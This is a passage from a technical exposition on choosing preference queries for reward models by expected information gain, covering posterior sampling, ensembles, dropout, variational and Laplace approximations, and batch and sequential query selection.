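The method requires N × M evaluations. With N = 10,000 and M = 100, that is a million evaluations, and both error terms are 1/10,000, ignoring constants. An ordinary average reaches the same error with 10,000 evaluations. In general, it is best to make M proportional to √N, and the mean squared error then falls as T^(−2/3), where T is the total number of evaluations. Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore takes a thousand times as much computation, compared with a hundred times for an ordinary average. In a test problem with a known answer, the error fell at these rates, and runs that kept M fixed converged to a wrong value.

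Other methods converge faster than nested Monte Carlo. Rainforth and colleagues describe a scheme by Goda and others that removes the bias completely by combining estimates with different values of M. Chen and colleagues compare how the computation required grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. It grows as ε⁻³ for nested Monte Carlo and roughly as ε⁻¹ for two methods that spread their sample points evenly instead of at random, though the ε⁻¹ rate requires much stronger smoothness assumptions.

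### Why two possible answers make this easier

For a single comparison, none of these refinements are necessary. The person can only pick A or B, so we can add up both cases instead of simulating an answer. Let pₙ be the probability that the person prefers A if θₙ is right, and let h be the entropy of a two-way choice, as before. Then

EIG(q) ≈ h((1/N) Σₙ pₙ) − (1/N) Σₙ h(pₙ)

This version uses the same N samples for both terms. The paper on nested estimators proves that its mean squared error is of order 1/N, the same as for an ordinary average, whenever the number of possible outcomes is fixed and small. In the paper's test on a design problem from psychology, the error fell at the predicted rate, much faster than the nested version's.

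In practice a modest number of samples is enough. Query A from the earlier table has a gain of 0.354 bits. With a thousand random draws from the three possible reward functions, the estimate of that gain has a standard error of about 0.008 bits and a bias of only about 0.0003 bits.

The bias matters when there are very few draws. Five draws would underestimate the gain by about 0.06 bits on average, or a sixth of the total. With one draw, the two terms are equal, so every query scores zero. A single trained network, however accurate, therefore cannot be used to choose queries by information gain.

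The pool does not add much difficulty either. A network has to score each answer once per sample of θ, and the pairs then need only subtraction and the entropy function. For the pool of 10,000 answers and 45,000 queries described earlier, a thousand samples of θ require ten million scores. This is a real expense for a large language model, but we can reduce it by using fewer samples or a smaller pool. (Sets of queries are harder, because 20 comparisons have about a million possible combinations of answers.)

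If we could draw samples of θ from the posterior, we could estimate the expected information gain of every query in the pool with ordinary averages over those samples. The term "doubly intractable" therefore overstates the difficulty of a single pairwise query.

### How hard it is to sample the posterior

For a large network, the covariance matrix of even a Gaussian posterior is too large to store. A model with 8 billion parameters has a covariance matrix with 3.2 × 10¹⁹ distinct entries. At four bytes each, they would take up 128 million terabytes, while the parameters themselves fit in 32 gigabytes. The standard method of sampling from such a Gaussian also requires factorizing the matrix, which would take more than 5,000 years at 10¹⁸ operations per second. By contrast, the matrix for a last layer with 4,096 weights takes up 34 megabytes.

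These figures rule out one representation of the posterior. A Markov chain does not need the matrix, because it stores only the current θ and computes gradients, but it takes many steps. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, measured how much computation those steps require for an image classifier with 20 layers. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient to make long moves between samples, on 512 of Google's specialized processors. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and every step needed a gradient over all 40,960 training images. They ran three chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 samples of each. This required as much computation as over 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. They wanted the best available picture of the true posterior as a standard for judging faster approximations,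 and did not propose this as a practical method.

Each step would take much less computation with a preference dataset of 500 labels than with 40,960 images. But each round of queries changes the posterior. We can reuse old samples for a while by weighting each one by the probability of the new labels under that sample. After enough new labels, nearly all the weight falls on a few samples, and we have to run the chain again.

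It is also hard to know when a chain has run long enough. Izmailov and colleagues found that their chains agreed well on most predictions, but that some individual weights had clearly not settled. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) tested the same samples on corrupted images. On some types of corruption, accuracy differed by up to 8% between chains, noticeably more than within a chain, which suggests that the chains were exploring different regions. So even this run may not have covered the full posterior.

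Piccioli and colleagues have a better test of convergence, but it works only with artificial labels. They draw the parameters of a "teacher" network from the prior and use that network to label the data. The teacher's parameters are then a sample from the posterior, so a chain that starts there has already converged, and a second chain started elsewhere should eventually agree with it. When people provide the labels, no such sample is available, and two chains that agree might both be stuck in the same wrong region.

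### What the theorems prove

Sampling the posterior of a neural network is NP-hard in general, as Piccioli and colleagues note. This is a worst-case result, meaning that no algorithm can sample efficiently for every network and dataset unless P = NP. Training a neural network to the best possible fit is also NP-hard, yet engineers routinely train useful networks.

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) gives a more specific result for diffusion models, which generate images and other data. The paper constructs a distribution that is easy to sample from until we condition on an observation. Sampling then amounts to inverting a function that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can invert. This shows that conditioning on data can make an easy distribution hard to sample from, although the paper doesn't prove this for reward models.

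The theorem closest to preference learning comes from Bandeira and colleagues, who study non-linear regression with many parameters. They prove that a Markov chain can take exponentially long to reach a peak even when it is the only one and the likelihood rises steadily towards it. It had long been clear that a chain can take exponentially long to cross a deep valley between two peaks.

A chain that moves in small steps rarely reaches the region around the true parameters because that region has so little volume compared with the space further out. In 100 dimensions, a ball of half the radius has less than 10⁻³⁰ of the volume. The labels fit better as θ approaches the true parameters, but over part of the way the volume shrinks faster than the fit improves. As a result, a shell around the region has less total posterior probability than the space outside it, even though the region itself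 holds almost all of the probability. The chain has to cross that shell, and random steps nearly always lead back out.

The theorem applies to chains that begin from a poor starting point and take small steps. Bandeira and colleagues note that samplers with larger, non-local moves might avoid the problem, and that earlier guarantees for non-linear models assume a good starting point. According to *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), recent methods train several networks first and then start a chain from each, rather than from a random θ.

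Unlike in the linear case, no sampling method has a general guarantee for non-linear reward models, but these results do not show that the posterior of a typical reward model, given a few thousand human choices, is hard to sample.

Sampling has also become faster. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that it now takes about as long as training, once each chain has a good starting point, where it used to take 10 or 100 times longer. In one small regression problem, it took 35 separately trained networks to match the predictions of a single chain, and training them took longer than running the chain. They collect successful examples with at least 11 million sampled parameters. In the largest, researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion parameters in a version of Llama 3, which made the model better at recognizing unfamiliar text but slightly worse at predicting English.

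For the small reward networks common in robotics, this is a strong reason to try a sampler before ruling it out. The reason is weaker for a language model whose parameters are all trained. Sommer and Rügamer say that most current applications involve only millions of parameters, and they list exploring the whole posterior as an unsolved problem. Their evidence also mostly concerns prediction quality, which can be good even if the samples miss part of the posterior.

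### Ensembles

Most work on neural reward models replaces posterior samples with something that takes less compute. The simplest substitute is an ensemble, a handful of networks trained on the same labels from different random starting points. We put each network's prediction into the formula as though it were a draw from the posterior.

However, each network is at or near a peak of the posterior, while true posterior samples also spread out around the peaks. This can distort the estimated gain. With a linear reward model, for example, the posterior has one peak, so all the networks would arrive at the same θ and every query would have an estimated gain of zero, even after only three labels. Neural networks trained from different random starts reach different peaks, and their disagreement captures part of the uncertainty. But the ensemble gives every peak it finds the same weight, regardless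 of how much posterior probability surrounds it. According to Sommer and Rügamer, ensembles are a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

Training each network on a resampled version of the data, as Christiano and colleagues did, adds some of the missing spread. *Multi-modal Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates with Conjugate Last-Layer Estimation* (2025) notes that such an ensemble can approximate the posterior when the prior is uninformative. Even plain ensembles do fairly well in practice. Izmailov and colleagues compared several methods with their long Markov chains and found that predictions from ensembles were closer to those of the chains than predictions from standard variational inference were.

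### Dropout

Dropout needs only one network. During training, it switches off a random subset of the units at each step. If we keep doing this when the network makes predictions, each subset gives a slightly different reward function, which we can use as a sample. In effect, this replaces the posterior with a distribution in which each weight is either zero or its trained value.

The problem with dropout is that the designer sets the amount of randomness in advance. If units drop out 10% of the time, the standard deviation of each weight is a third of its mean, whether the network has been trained on ten labels or ten thousand. A true posterior narrows as labels arrive, but dropout predictions become more certain only if training happens to find weights that make them less sensitive to which units are missing.

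Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared ensembles with dropout on simulated control tasks, using computer-generated labels. They first checked which tasks needed a good reward model. Many standard tasks did not, because training with a constant reward worked nearly as well. The table shows the tasks they selected because the reward did make a difference. In the last two columns, queries were chosen using expected information gain. A score of 100 matches training with the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour.

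| Task | Random queries | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 89.2 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 71.0 | 44.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 100.6 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 92.1 | 84.2 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 79.6 | 158.8 | 65.4 |

With dropout, choosing queries by information gain was worse than choosing them at random in all five tasks. With an ensemble, it was better in three tasks, about equal in one and worse in one. Each score is an average of only three runs, so the small differences mean little, but the dropout result is consistent across tasks and agrees with Zhou and Biyik's. Both methods used the same formula, so the poor results come from the approximate posterior.

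### Variational methods

Variational inference starts with a family of simple distributions and uses optimization to find the member closest to the posterior. The most common family for neural networks is Gaussians in which the weights are independent. Each Gaussian needs two numbers per weight, so this approach is feasible even for 8 billion parameters.

Leaving out the correlations can lead to a poor choice of queries. In the linear model with weights for brevity and politeness, suppose that every query so far offered a brief, blunt answer and a long, polite one. From the labels we learn which quality matters more to the person, but little about how much both matter. If each weight has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the closest Gaussian with independent weights, by the usual measure, gives each a variance of only 0.19.

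We can compare two possible queries using the exact formula for numerical answers with s² = 1. In the first, one answer is both briefer and more polite than the other, and the true gain is 1.13 bits. The second is another trade-off between brevity and politeness, and its true gain is 0.13 bits. The approximation gives both queries a gain of 0.23 bits, because the approximate posterior has lost the information that makes the first nearly nine times as valuable as the second. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, such as the one the Laplace approximation provides, would keep that information.

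Variational methods can also estimate the gain itself. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) avoids nested sampling by learning a function that approximates p(y | q) for all answers at once, which gives an upper bound on the gain, or one that approximates the posterior for each possible answer, which gives a lower bound. The typical error falls as T^(−1/2), as for an ordinary average, but the estimate converges to the wrong value if the chosen family does not contain the true distribution. In a test of learning an economic agent's preferences from its responses to offers, the upper-bound method had a mean squared error of 0.003, compared with 0.16 for nested Monte Carlo with the same amount of computation.

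That method adds little for a comparison between two options, because the predicted distribution of the label is a single probability, which averaging over samples already estimates well. The method also requires samples from the current posterior as input, so it does not solve the problem of obtaining them.

A more radical approach avoids the posterior altogether. Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) report in *TESTBED* that it has become the norm in Bayesian experimental design to train a neural network, before the experiment starts, to choose each query directly from the earlier queries and answers. The network is trained on simulated experiments, with θ drawn from the prior, which is easy to sample. For a neural reward model, this means simulating thousands of people whose preferences are networks with random weights. The queries would then suit these simulated people, but a prior over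 billions of weights gives little assurance that real people resemble them.

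## Choosing batches and sequences of queries

Even if we could compute the expected information gain of every query exactly, we would usually ask queries in batches, so that annotators don't have to wait after each answer while engineers refit the reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which tests selection rules on a public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, uses batches of 50 for this reason. Choosing a batch is harder than choosing one query because the labels in a batch can provide some of the same information.

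### The number of possible batches

Suppose that the pool contains 20,000 queries and we want labels for 125 of them. The number of different batches is

20,000! / (125! × 19,875!) ≈ 1.5 × 10³²⁸

Scoring 20,000 queries one by one takes 20,000 evaluations. Since order within a batch makes no difference, there are about 200 million possible pairs, which a computer can check, but 1.3 trillion sets of three. *BayesAME* (2026), which is about choosing test items to evaluate a model, gives a closed formula for the best pair and uses approximate methods for larger batches.

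Scoring even one batch is also hard. The answers to 125 comparisons can form 2¹²⁵ patterns, or about 4 × 10³⁷, and the label form of the expected information gain depends on the probability of every pattern.

### Why the top-scoring queries make a poor batch

The simplest way to fill a batch is to score every query separately and take the 125 highest. This tends to select near-duplicates, because similar queries have similar scores. Preference data contains many similar queries. If a prompt has ten answers, each answer appears in nine pairs. When the model is unsure about the reward of one unusual answer, all nine pairs can score highly, although labelling a few of them might remove most of the uncertainty.

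The exact formula for numerical answers shows how much information a batch can lose when queries are chosen by their individual scores. Suppose a linear model has independent weights for brevity and politeness, each with variance 1, and noise of variance 1. The pool has 125 queries whose options differ only by 1.01 units of brevity, and another 125 whose options differ only by 1 unit of politeness. Every brevity query scores slightly higher than every politeness query, so the top 125 are all about brevity. Their individual scores add up to 63 bits, but the batch provides only 3.5 bits because the queries all measure the same weight. A batch with 63 brevity queries and 62 politeness queries would provide 6 bits.

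Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) demonstrated the problem in *BatchBALD* using images of handwritten digits. They added two slightly noisy copies of every training image to the pool and chose ten images at a time. Choosing the ten images with the highest scores led to lower accuracy than choosing at random.

### Scoring a batch as a whole

BatchBALD, the method that Kirsch and colleagues propose, uses the information gain of the whole set. If we know θ, the labels are independent, so their noise terms simply add up:

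EIG(q₁, …, q_b) = H[y₁, …, y_b] − Σᵢ E_θ H[yᵢ | θ]

The joint entropy H[y₁, …, y_b] accounts for the overlap. It is lower than the sum of the labels' separate entropies if two labels are likely to agree.

For example, query D from the earlier table had preference probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 under three equally likely reward functions, and a gain of 0.84 bits. If the pool also contains a near copy of D with the same probabilities, the two labels will both favor the first option with probability 0.653, both favor the second with probability 0.327, and disagree with probability 0.020. Their joint entropy is 1.06 bits and their noise is 0.16 bits, so the pair's gain is 0.90 bits. Query A's gain was only 0.35 bits, but D and A together gain 0.95 bits. Adding the separate gains would wrongly rank D and its copy first, with 1.68 bits compared with 1.19 bits for D and A.

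We can calculate the joint entropy from the probability of each pattern of labels. To estimate that probability, we draw K samples of θ, multiply the label probabilities under each sample, and average the products. Kirsch and colleagues list every pattern when the batch is small and draw 10,000 random patterns when that is faster. With two possible answers per comparison, listing every pattern is faster for up to 13 comparisons.

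They build the batch one query at a time and reuse the products from earlier steps. The number of operations is then roughly proportional to the product of the batch size, the number of patterns, the pool size and K. For our batch of 125, with 10,000 patterns and K = 100 samples of θ, this is about five trillion operations, compared with a few million for scoring each query separately. A graphics processor can still do that quickly.

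The number of samples limits the method more than the arithmetic does. The estimated gain of a batch cannot exceed log₂ K bits, because that is the most information needed to identify one of K samples. This limit is 6.6 bits for 100 samples and 10 bits for 1,000, while 125 comparisons can provide up to 125 bits. As the estimate approaches the limit, every further query adds almost nothing to it, and we end up picking among them based on sampling error. A large batch therefore needs many more samples of θ than a single query does.

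Kirsch and colleagues used 10 to 100 samples, drawn with dropout, and mostly small batches. On the original digits, with batches of ten, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 when choosing the images with the highest separate scores. It did almost as well as choosing one image at a time, and its accuracy fell only slightly with batches of 40. On a harder dataset with 47 kinds of letters and digits, BatchBALD beat random selection, but choosing by separate scores did not. These results show that joint scoring can remove redundancy, but they come from image labelling and don't measure how many preference labels it would save.

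Some methods avoid duplicates with less computation. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) approximates the BatchBALD score to make larger batches practical. Other methods add random noise to each query's score, or pick a varied subset of the highest-scoring queries. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) argues that such methods have settings that need adjusting for each dataset. In active learning we collect the labels only once, so we can't try several settings and keep the best.

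### Why the search is hard even for a linear model

For a linear reward model with numerical answers and Gaussian noise, we can calculate the joint gain without samples or label patterns. Let each column of a matrix C be the feature difference of one query, scaled so that the prior and the noise both have variance 1. Then

EIG = ½ log₂ det(I + CᵀC)

For 125 queries, this is the determinant of a 125 × 125 matrix, which a computer can calculate in a fraction of a second. But finding the best columns is NP-hard, as is sampling the posterior of a neural network.

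William Welch proved the original hardness result in 1982 for D-optimal design, which maximizes the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Ipsen and Saibaba (2025), in *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard*, explain that Welch's proof starts from the Hamiltonian circuit problem, which is to decide whether a closed route through a network can visit every point exactly once. Welch allowed a design to repeat the same experiment. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Subdata Selection*, extend the result to sets without repeats. If the pool contains n copies of every experiment, choosing the best n entries is the same as solving Welch's problem, so selection without repeats is at least as hard.

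Eswar, Rao and Saibaba (2024), in *Bayesian D-Optimal Experimental Designs via Column Subset Selection*, prove hardness for the version with a prior. They study where to place sensors, but the quantity they maximize is the joint gain above, apart from a constant factor. Their proof uses a puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets. We have 3m objects and a list of triples, and have to say whether some m of the triples cover every object exactly once. This puzzle is NP-complete. The proof turns it into a choice of queries:

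1. Create one feature for each object and one query for each triple. The query's feature difference is 1/√3 for the three objects in the triple and 0 for the rest, so it has length 1 and the query alone gains 0.5 bits.
2. If two triples have no object in common, their queries measure unrelated combinations of weights and together gain 1 bit. If they share one object, they gain 0.98 bits, and if they share two, 0.92 bits.
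3. A batch of m queries can therefore gain at most m/2 bits, and it reaches this maximum only if no two of its triples overlap.
4. Since m triples without overlaps contain all 3m objects, the best batch gains m/2 bits exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

An efficient method for finding the best batch would therefore solve every such puzzle efficiently. Restricting queries to pairwise comparisons doesn't make the problem easier, because we can choose the options in each query to give any feature difference we like.

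As with sampling, this is a worst-case result, and it does not rule out methods that come close. But Ipsen and Saibaba prove that if there is no prior and the batch has at most a third as many queries as features, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the largest determinant unless P = NP. A batch of 125 for a last layer with 4,096 weights is within that size limit.

### Greedy selection

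The most common remedy is to start with an empty batch and keep adding the query that raises the joint gain most. For our pool this takes about 2.5 million evaluations instead of 10³²⁸.

Greedy selection can miss the best batch. This happens in the brevity and politeness example if we add a third query, where one answer is 0.75 units briefer and 0.75 units more polite than the other. This query gains 0.54 bits, more than the one-unit brevity query or the one-unit politeness query, so the greedy method picks it first. Adding either of those queries brings the total to 0.94 bits, but the two of them together would have gained 1 bit.

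The greedy batch has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the gain of the best batch of the same size. Kirsch and colleagues prove that the joint gain is submodular, meaning that a query adds no more to a batch than it would to a smaller part of that batch. The bound then follows from a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser and others.

Let the gap be the difference in gain between the best batch of b queries and our unfinished batch. Adding all b queries to our batch would close the gap. Because returns diminish, at least one of those queries would close at least 1/b of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After b greedy steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/b)ᵇ of the original, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

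The guarantee requires that an empty batch scores zero, that adding a query never lowers the score, and that the score is submodular. The expected information gain meets these conditions as long as the labels are independent given θ. The proof does not require a linear reward, so it also applies to neural networks. The proof would fail if, for instance, an annotator's answer to one query influenced the next in a way the model does not account for.

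The usual criterion is the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Singh and Xie (2018), in *Approximation Algorithms for D-optimal Design*, point out that without a prior this criterion is submodular but can be negative, so the standard guarantees do not directly apply. With fewer queries than features, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The Bayesian version is log det(I + CᵀC), where the prior contributes the identity matrix, so an empty batch scores zero.

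The guarantee also requires the exact score at every step. With a neural reward model we can only estimate the gain from samples of θ, so greedy selection may reach 63% of the best gain for those samples but much less for the true posterior. The guarantee also applies only to information gain, and a design with a higher gain can still give a less accurate estimate. In one of Eswar and colleagues' tests, which used ten sensors to map underground structure, greedy selection had the highest information score of four methods but also the largest reconstruction error, 40% compared with 31% for the other three.

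### Relaxing the choice

Another approach is to choose fractions of queries. Each query i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1/n, where n is the batch size, and the weights add up to 1. A batch of n queries corresponds to n weights of 1/n, with zero for the rest. If the weights can also take values in between, the logarithm of the determinant of Σ wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is the feature difference for query i, becomes a concave function of the weights, so a solver can find the global maximum. Rounding then turns the weights back into a batch.

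Yang and colleagues round the relaxed solution by keeping the n queries with the largest weights. The relaxed problem allows every real batch as well as fractional ones, so its maximum is at least as high as the value of the best real batch. We can therefore subtract the rounded batch's value from this maximum to find the most it could fall short of the optimum, even though we don't know the optimum.

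In their test, the program chose 1,000 of 100,000 observations for a linear regression with ten features. The result was within about 0.001% of the upper limit and took 0.6 seconds on a laptop. A random sample had an efficiency of 42%, so it would have needed about 2.4 times as many observations to reach the same determinant. Although the problem is NP-hard in general, it can therefore have a nearly optimal solution in practice. The authors warn that the two limits may be further apart for small datasets, and they simulated regression data, not human choices. For logistic models, the information also depends on the unknown θ, so the program needs a guess of θ to start.

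Singh and Xie round by drawing a random batch in which queries with larger weights are more likely to appear. They prove that the result is at least 1/e as good as the best batch on average, when the score is the determinant to the power of one over the number of features. They also give a deterministic version. This requires at least as many queries as features. With more queries, a related method gets within a fraction ε of the optimum if the batch size is at least

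4m/ε + (12/ε²) log(1/ε)

where m is the number of features. With ten features, a batch of 125 is enough to guarantee half of the best score, but getting within 10% requires about 3,200 queries. With 4,096 features, it requires about 167,000. These are worst-case guarantees, so a smaller batch may do much better than they promise, as it did in Yang and colleagues' test.

### ED-PBRL

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) applies relaxation to preference queries that do not come from a fixed pool. Its method, ED-PBRL, learns which style of picture a person likes by writing several prompts for an image generator and having the person pick the best of the resulting images.

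Suppose each prompt has six parts, chosen from a vocabulary of 1,000 words and phrases, and each query compares four prompts. There are 10¹⁸ possible prompts and about 10⁷² ways to fill the four places. ED-PBRL instead uses four random prompt generators and solves for how often each one uses each word or phrase at each position. This leaves 4 × 6 × 1,000, or 24,000, unknowns.

The Fisher information of a choice depends on how likely each option is to win, which depends on the unknown preferences. Schacht and colleagues replace each probability with 1/K, where K is the number of options. The information at each position is then the spread of the options' features around their average. They prove that standard summaries of the resulting matrix are concave in the 24,000 frequencies, so the Frank-Wolfe algorithm can find the global maximum by solving a series of ordinary reinforcement learning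 problems. The prompts are then random samples from the four writers.

Replacing the probabilities with 1/K treats every answer as equally noisy, so a comparison between options with very different features looks informative even when one option would almost certainly win. A variant in the same paper corrects this by updating the probabilities after each batch of answers. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features, in this case embeddings from the image-text model CLIP.

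In simulations with a known preference vector, such as one for sunny pictures, ED-PBRL recovered the vector with fewer queries than random prompts did. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini replaced the user and chose among four images according to ten styles. The learned reward predicted about 60% of its choices on new queries, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was about the same after 60 training choices as after 300, whereas with random prompts it was lower with less data. No people took part, so the experiments don't show whether human users would benefit as much.

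Schacht and colleagues also replaced the fixed vocabulary with four small language models that write the prompts freely. This makes the optimization non-concave, so finding a global maximum is no longer guaranteed. Training raised the information score and led the four models to write clearly different kinds of prompts.

### Planning a sequence

So far we have fixed the batch before any answers arrive. If we can update the model between queries, we can use the earlier answers to choose each new query. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, a D-optimal rule that ignored the labels did well early on, but its improvement then slowed. Uncertainty sampling, which used the labels, started more slowly but eventually performed almost as well as the best method.

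An optimal adaptive plan has to consider what each answer would allow us to ask next. Write B for the current posterior, B(q, y) for the posterior after answer y to query q, and V_t(B) for the largest total gain we can expect from t more queries. Then V₀(B) = 0, and

V_t(B) = max over q of [EIG(q; B) + Σ_y p(y | q, B) V_{t−1}(B(q, y))]

The first term in the brackets is the gain from the next answer. The sum is the expected gain from all later answers, if we choose those queries optimally too. With 20,000 queries and two answers each, every step multiplies the number of posteriors to consider by 40,000:

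| Queries left | Posteriors to consider | Single-query scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 800 million |
| 3 | 1.6 billion | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²² |

Some of these posteriors are the same, because the order of the answers doesn't matter. Even counting each set of labelled queries only once, planning 125 queries without repeats involves about 10³⁶³ posteriors, and for a neural network we can only approximate each one.

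### One-step lookahead and learned policies

The usual solution is to drop the sum and choose the query with the highest immediate gain, then update the posterior and repeat. This one-step lookahead needs only one posterior per query, and it is optimal when only one query is left. When more are left, it ignores how the current choice affects later ones. In the brevity and politeness example, it fails in the same way as greedy selection and ends up with 0.94 bits instead of 1. The annotator also has to wait for each update. Greedy batches avoid this wait, but their queries are chosen without the answers to others in the same batch.

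A learned design policy does the planning in advance. Rainforth and colleagues trace the idea to Huan and Marzouk (2016), who used dynamic programming to learn a rule that takes the current posterior and returns the next experiment. This still required updating the posterior during the experiment. A later method, deep adaptive design, avoids these updates by using a neural network trained on simulated experiments. Training maximizes the total gain over the sequence, so the network can learn to choose queries with a smaller immediate gain when they lead to a larger gain later. Once trained, it chooses each query almost instantly.

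Rainforth and colleagues report that deep adaptive design has chosen better experiments than one-step lookahead in several studies. They attribute this partly to planning ahead and partly to avoiding the errors of approximate posteriors, so the results don't show how much planning ahead contributes on its own. Deep adaptive design also needs a lot of training before the first query.

Long sequences and discrete choices also remain difficult for these methods. Training usually improves a design by small continuous changes, which are impossible when the design must be one of 20,000 pairs of texts. Learned policies are therefore most promising for short questionnaires that many people will answer, because one round of training is enough for all of them. A company that collects thousands of labels for a single reward model would use the policy only once, and over a much longer sequence.

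## The Laplace approximation

Every method described so far, except policies trained in advance, needs a posterior over θ. The Laplace approximation replaces this posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The Gaussian's width is set by the curvature there, so a sharper peak gives a narrower Gaussian. The idea dates from the 18th century, as Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues note in *Laplace Redux* (2021). *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) credits David MacKay with the first extensive study of it for neural networks, in 1992.

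### From the peak to a Gaussian

Let ℓ(θ) be the log-prior plus the log-likelihood. The posterior is exp ℓ(θ) divided by a constant that we usually can't compute, but we don't need the constant to find the peak or the curvature.

1. Find the peak θ̂, the value of θ that maximizes ℓ(θ). This is ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, because the logarithm of a Gaussian prior is such a penalty.
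2. Expand ℓ(θ) to second order around θ̂. The slope at a peak is zero, so the linear term disappears: ℓ(θ) ≈ ℓ(θ̂) − ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂). Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ at θ̂, with the sign reversed.
3. Take the exponential. The exponential of this quadratic is a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹.

For a linear reward model with prior covariance B, Stanford's course book derives a matrix of the form

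H = B⁻¹ + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

where xᵢ is the feature difference of query i and pᵢ is the predicted probability of one of its answers at θ̂. Compared with the formula for numerical answers, a label counts as a measurement of the reward difference with noise variance 1/(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). This is 4 when the two answers are equally likely and 11 when one of them has a probability of 0.9.

We can check the method on a model with a single weight, where a computer can integrate the true posterior. The prior is N(0, 1), the feature difference is 1, and the person prefers the first option. Then, up to a constant,

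ℓ(θ) = −θ²/2 + log σ(θ)

The slope is zero where θ = 1 − σ(θ), which gives θ̂ = 0.40. The curvature there is 1 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 1.24, so the variance is 1/1.24 = 0.81. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.83.

### Scoring queries with the Gaussian

The most general way to use the Gaussian is to draw values of θ from it and estimate the expected information gain from these samples, as before. For a linear reward model, we can skip the sampling because the reward difference for a query is Gaussian, with mean θ̂ · x and variance xᵀH⁻¹x, and both entropy terms are one-dimensional integrals over it. In the example, the expected gain from asking the same query again is 0.111 bits under the Laplace approximation and 0.113 bits under the exact posterior.

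We need the variance of the difference between the two rewards, not of each reward separately. The rewards of two similar answers might each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.95 between them. The variance of their difference is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1, so we would learn little from comparing the answers, even though we are unsure about both rewards.

With a neural network, the reward difference is not Gaussian even when θ is. Daxberger and colleagues warn that drawing θ from the Gaussian can give poor predictions if H leaves out the second derivatives of the network's output, as most versions do. They recommend also predicting with a first-order expansion of the network, which makes the reward difference Gaussian.

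### The cost of looking ahead

With the label form of the expected information gain, we need only one Laplace approximation per round. We need more approximations if we want to know the posterior after each possible answer, for example to find the query that would most reduce our uncertainty about a particular decision. Each label moves the posterior's peak and changes its curvature, so an exact lookahead requires refitting the model for both possible labels of every query, or 90,000 times for a pool of 45,000 queries.

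A shortcut keeps the peak fixed and adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to H. The entropy then falls by the same amount for either answer, and choosing the query with the largest fall is a form of D-optimal design. For the first query in the one-weight example, the true expected gain is 0.135 bits. Refitting the Laplace approximation for each answer and comparing entropies gives 0.155 bits, while the shortcut gives 0.161 bits. The label form gives the exact value here because it uses only the current distribution, which is still the Gaussian prior.

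*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar shortcut to choose test questions for a language model. The goal is to estimate the model's average accuracy, so the best question is the one that most reduces the estimate's variance. The paper treats the updated posterior as Gaussian and the average accuracy as linear near the current estimate, which gives a closed-form score for every question.

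Even one refit per label can be slow. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, the Laplace method took 355 minutes to process 60 labels. After each label, it retrained a small network on all the labels so far and recomputed the curvature. It took almost exactly as long with random queries, so nearly all of that time was spent refitting rather than scoring queries. Zhou and Biyik's own method took 12 minutes. It keeps a Gaussian over only 200 directions in parameter space and processes each label once.

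### Structured versions

H has one row and one column for every parameter, so for large networks researchers use versions that keep only part of H. A reward network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output has 5,440 weights, not counting biases.

| Version | Numbers stored | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 29.6 million | Nothing from H |
| Kronecker-factored | 16,785 | Correlations between layers, and some within each layer |
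| Diagonal | 5,440 | All correlations between weights |
| Last layer | 4,096 | Uncertainty about all earlier layers |

The full matrix for this network takes up about 118 megabytes, so a small robotics model may not need a structured version at all.

The diagonal version treats every weight as independent. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that this fails when weights are strongly correlated. In the earlier example, where every query traded brevity against politeness, the diagonal version makes the same mistake as variational inference with independent weights and misses the same valuable query.

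The Kronecker-factored version stores two small matrices for each layer, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing how the reward responds to the layer's outputs. Their Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, approximates the layer's part of H. For the middle layer, two 64 × 64 matrices replace one with 16.8 million entries. The approximation would be accurate if the inputs and the responses varied independently across the labelled options, which is rarely exactly true.

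### Last layers and adapters

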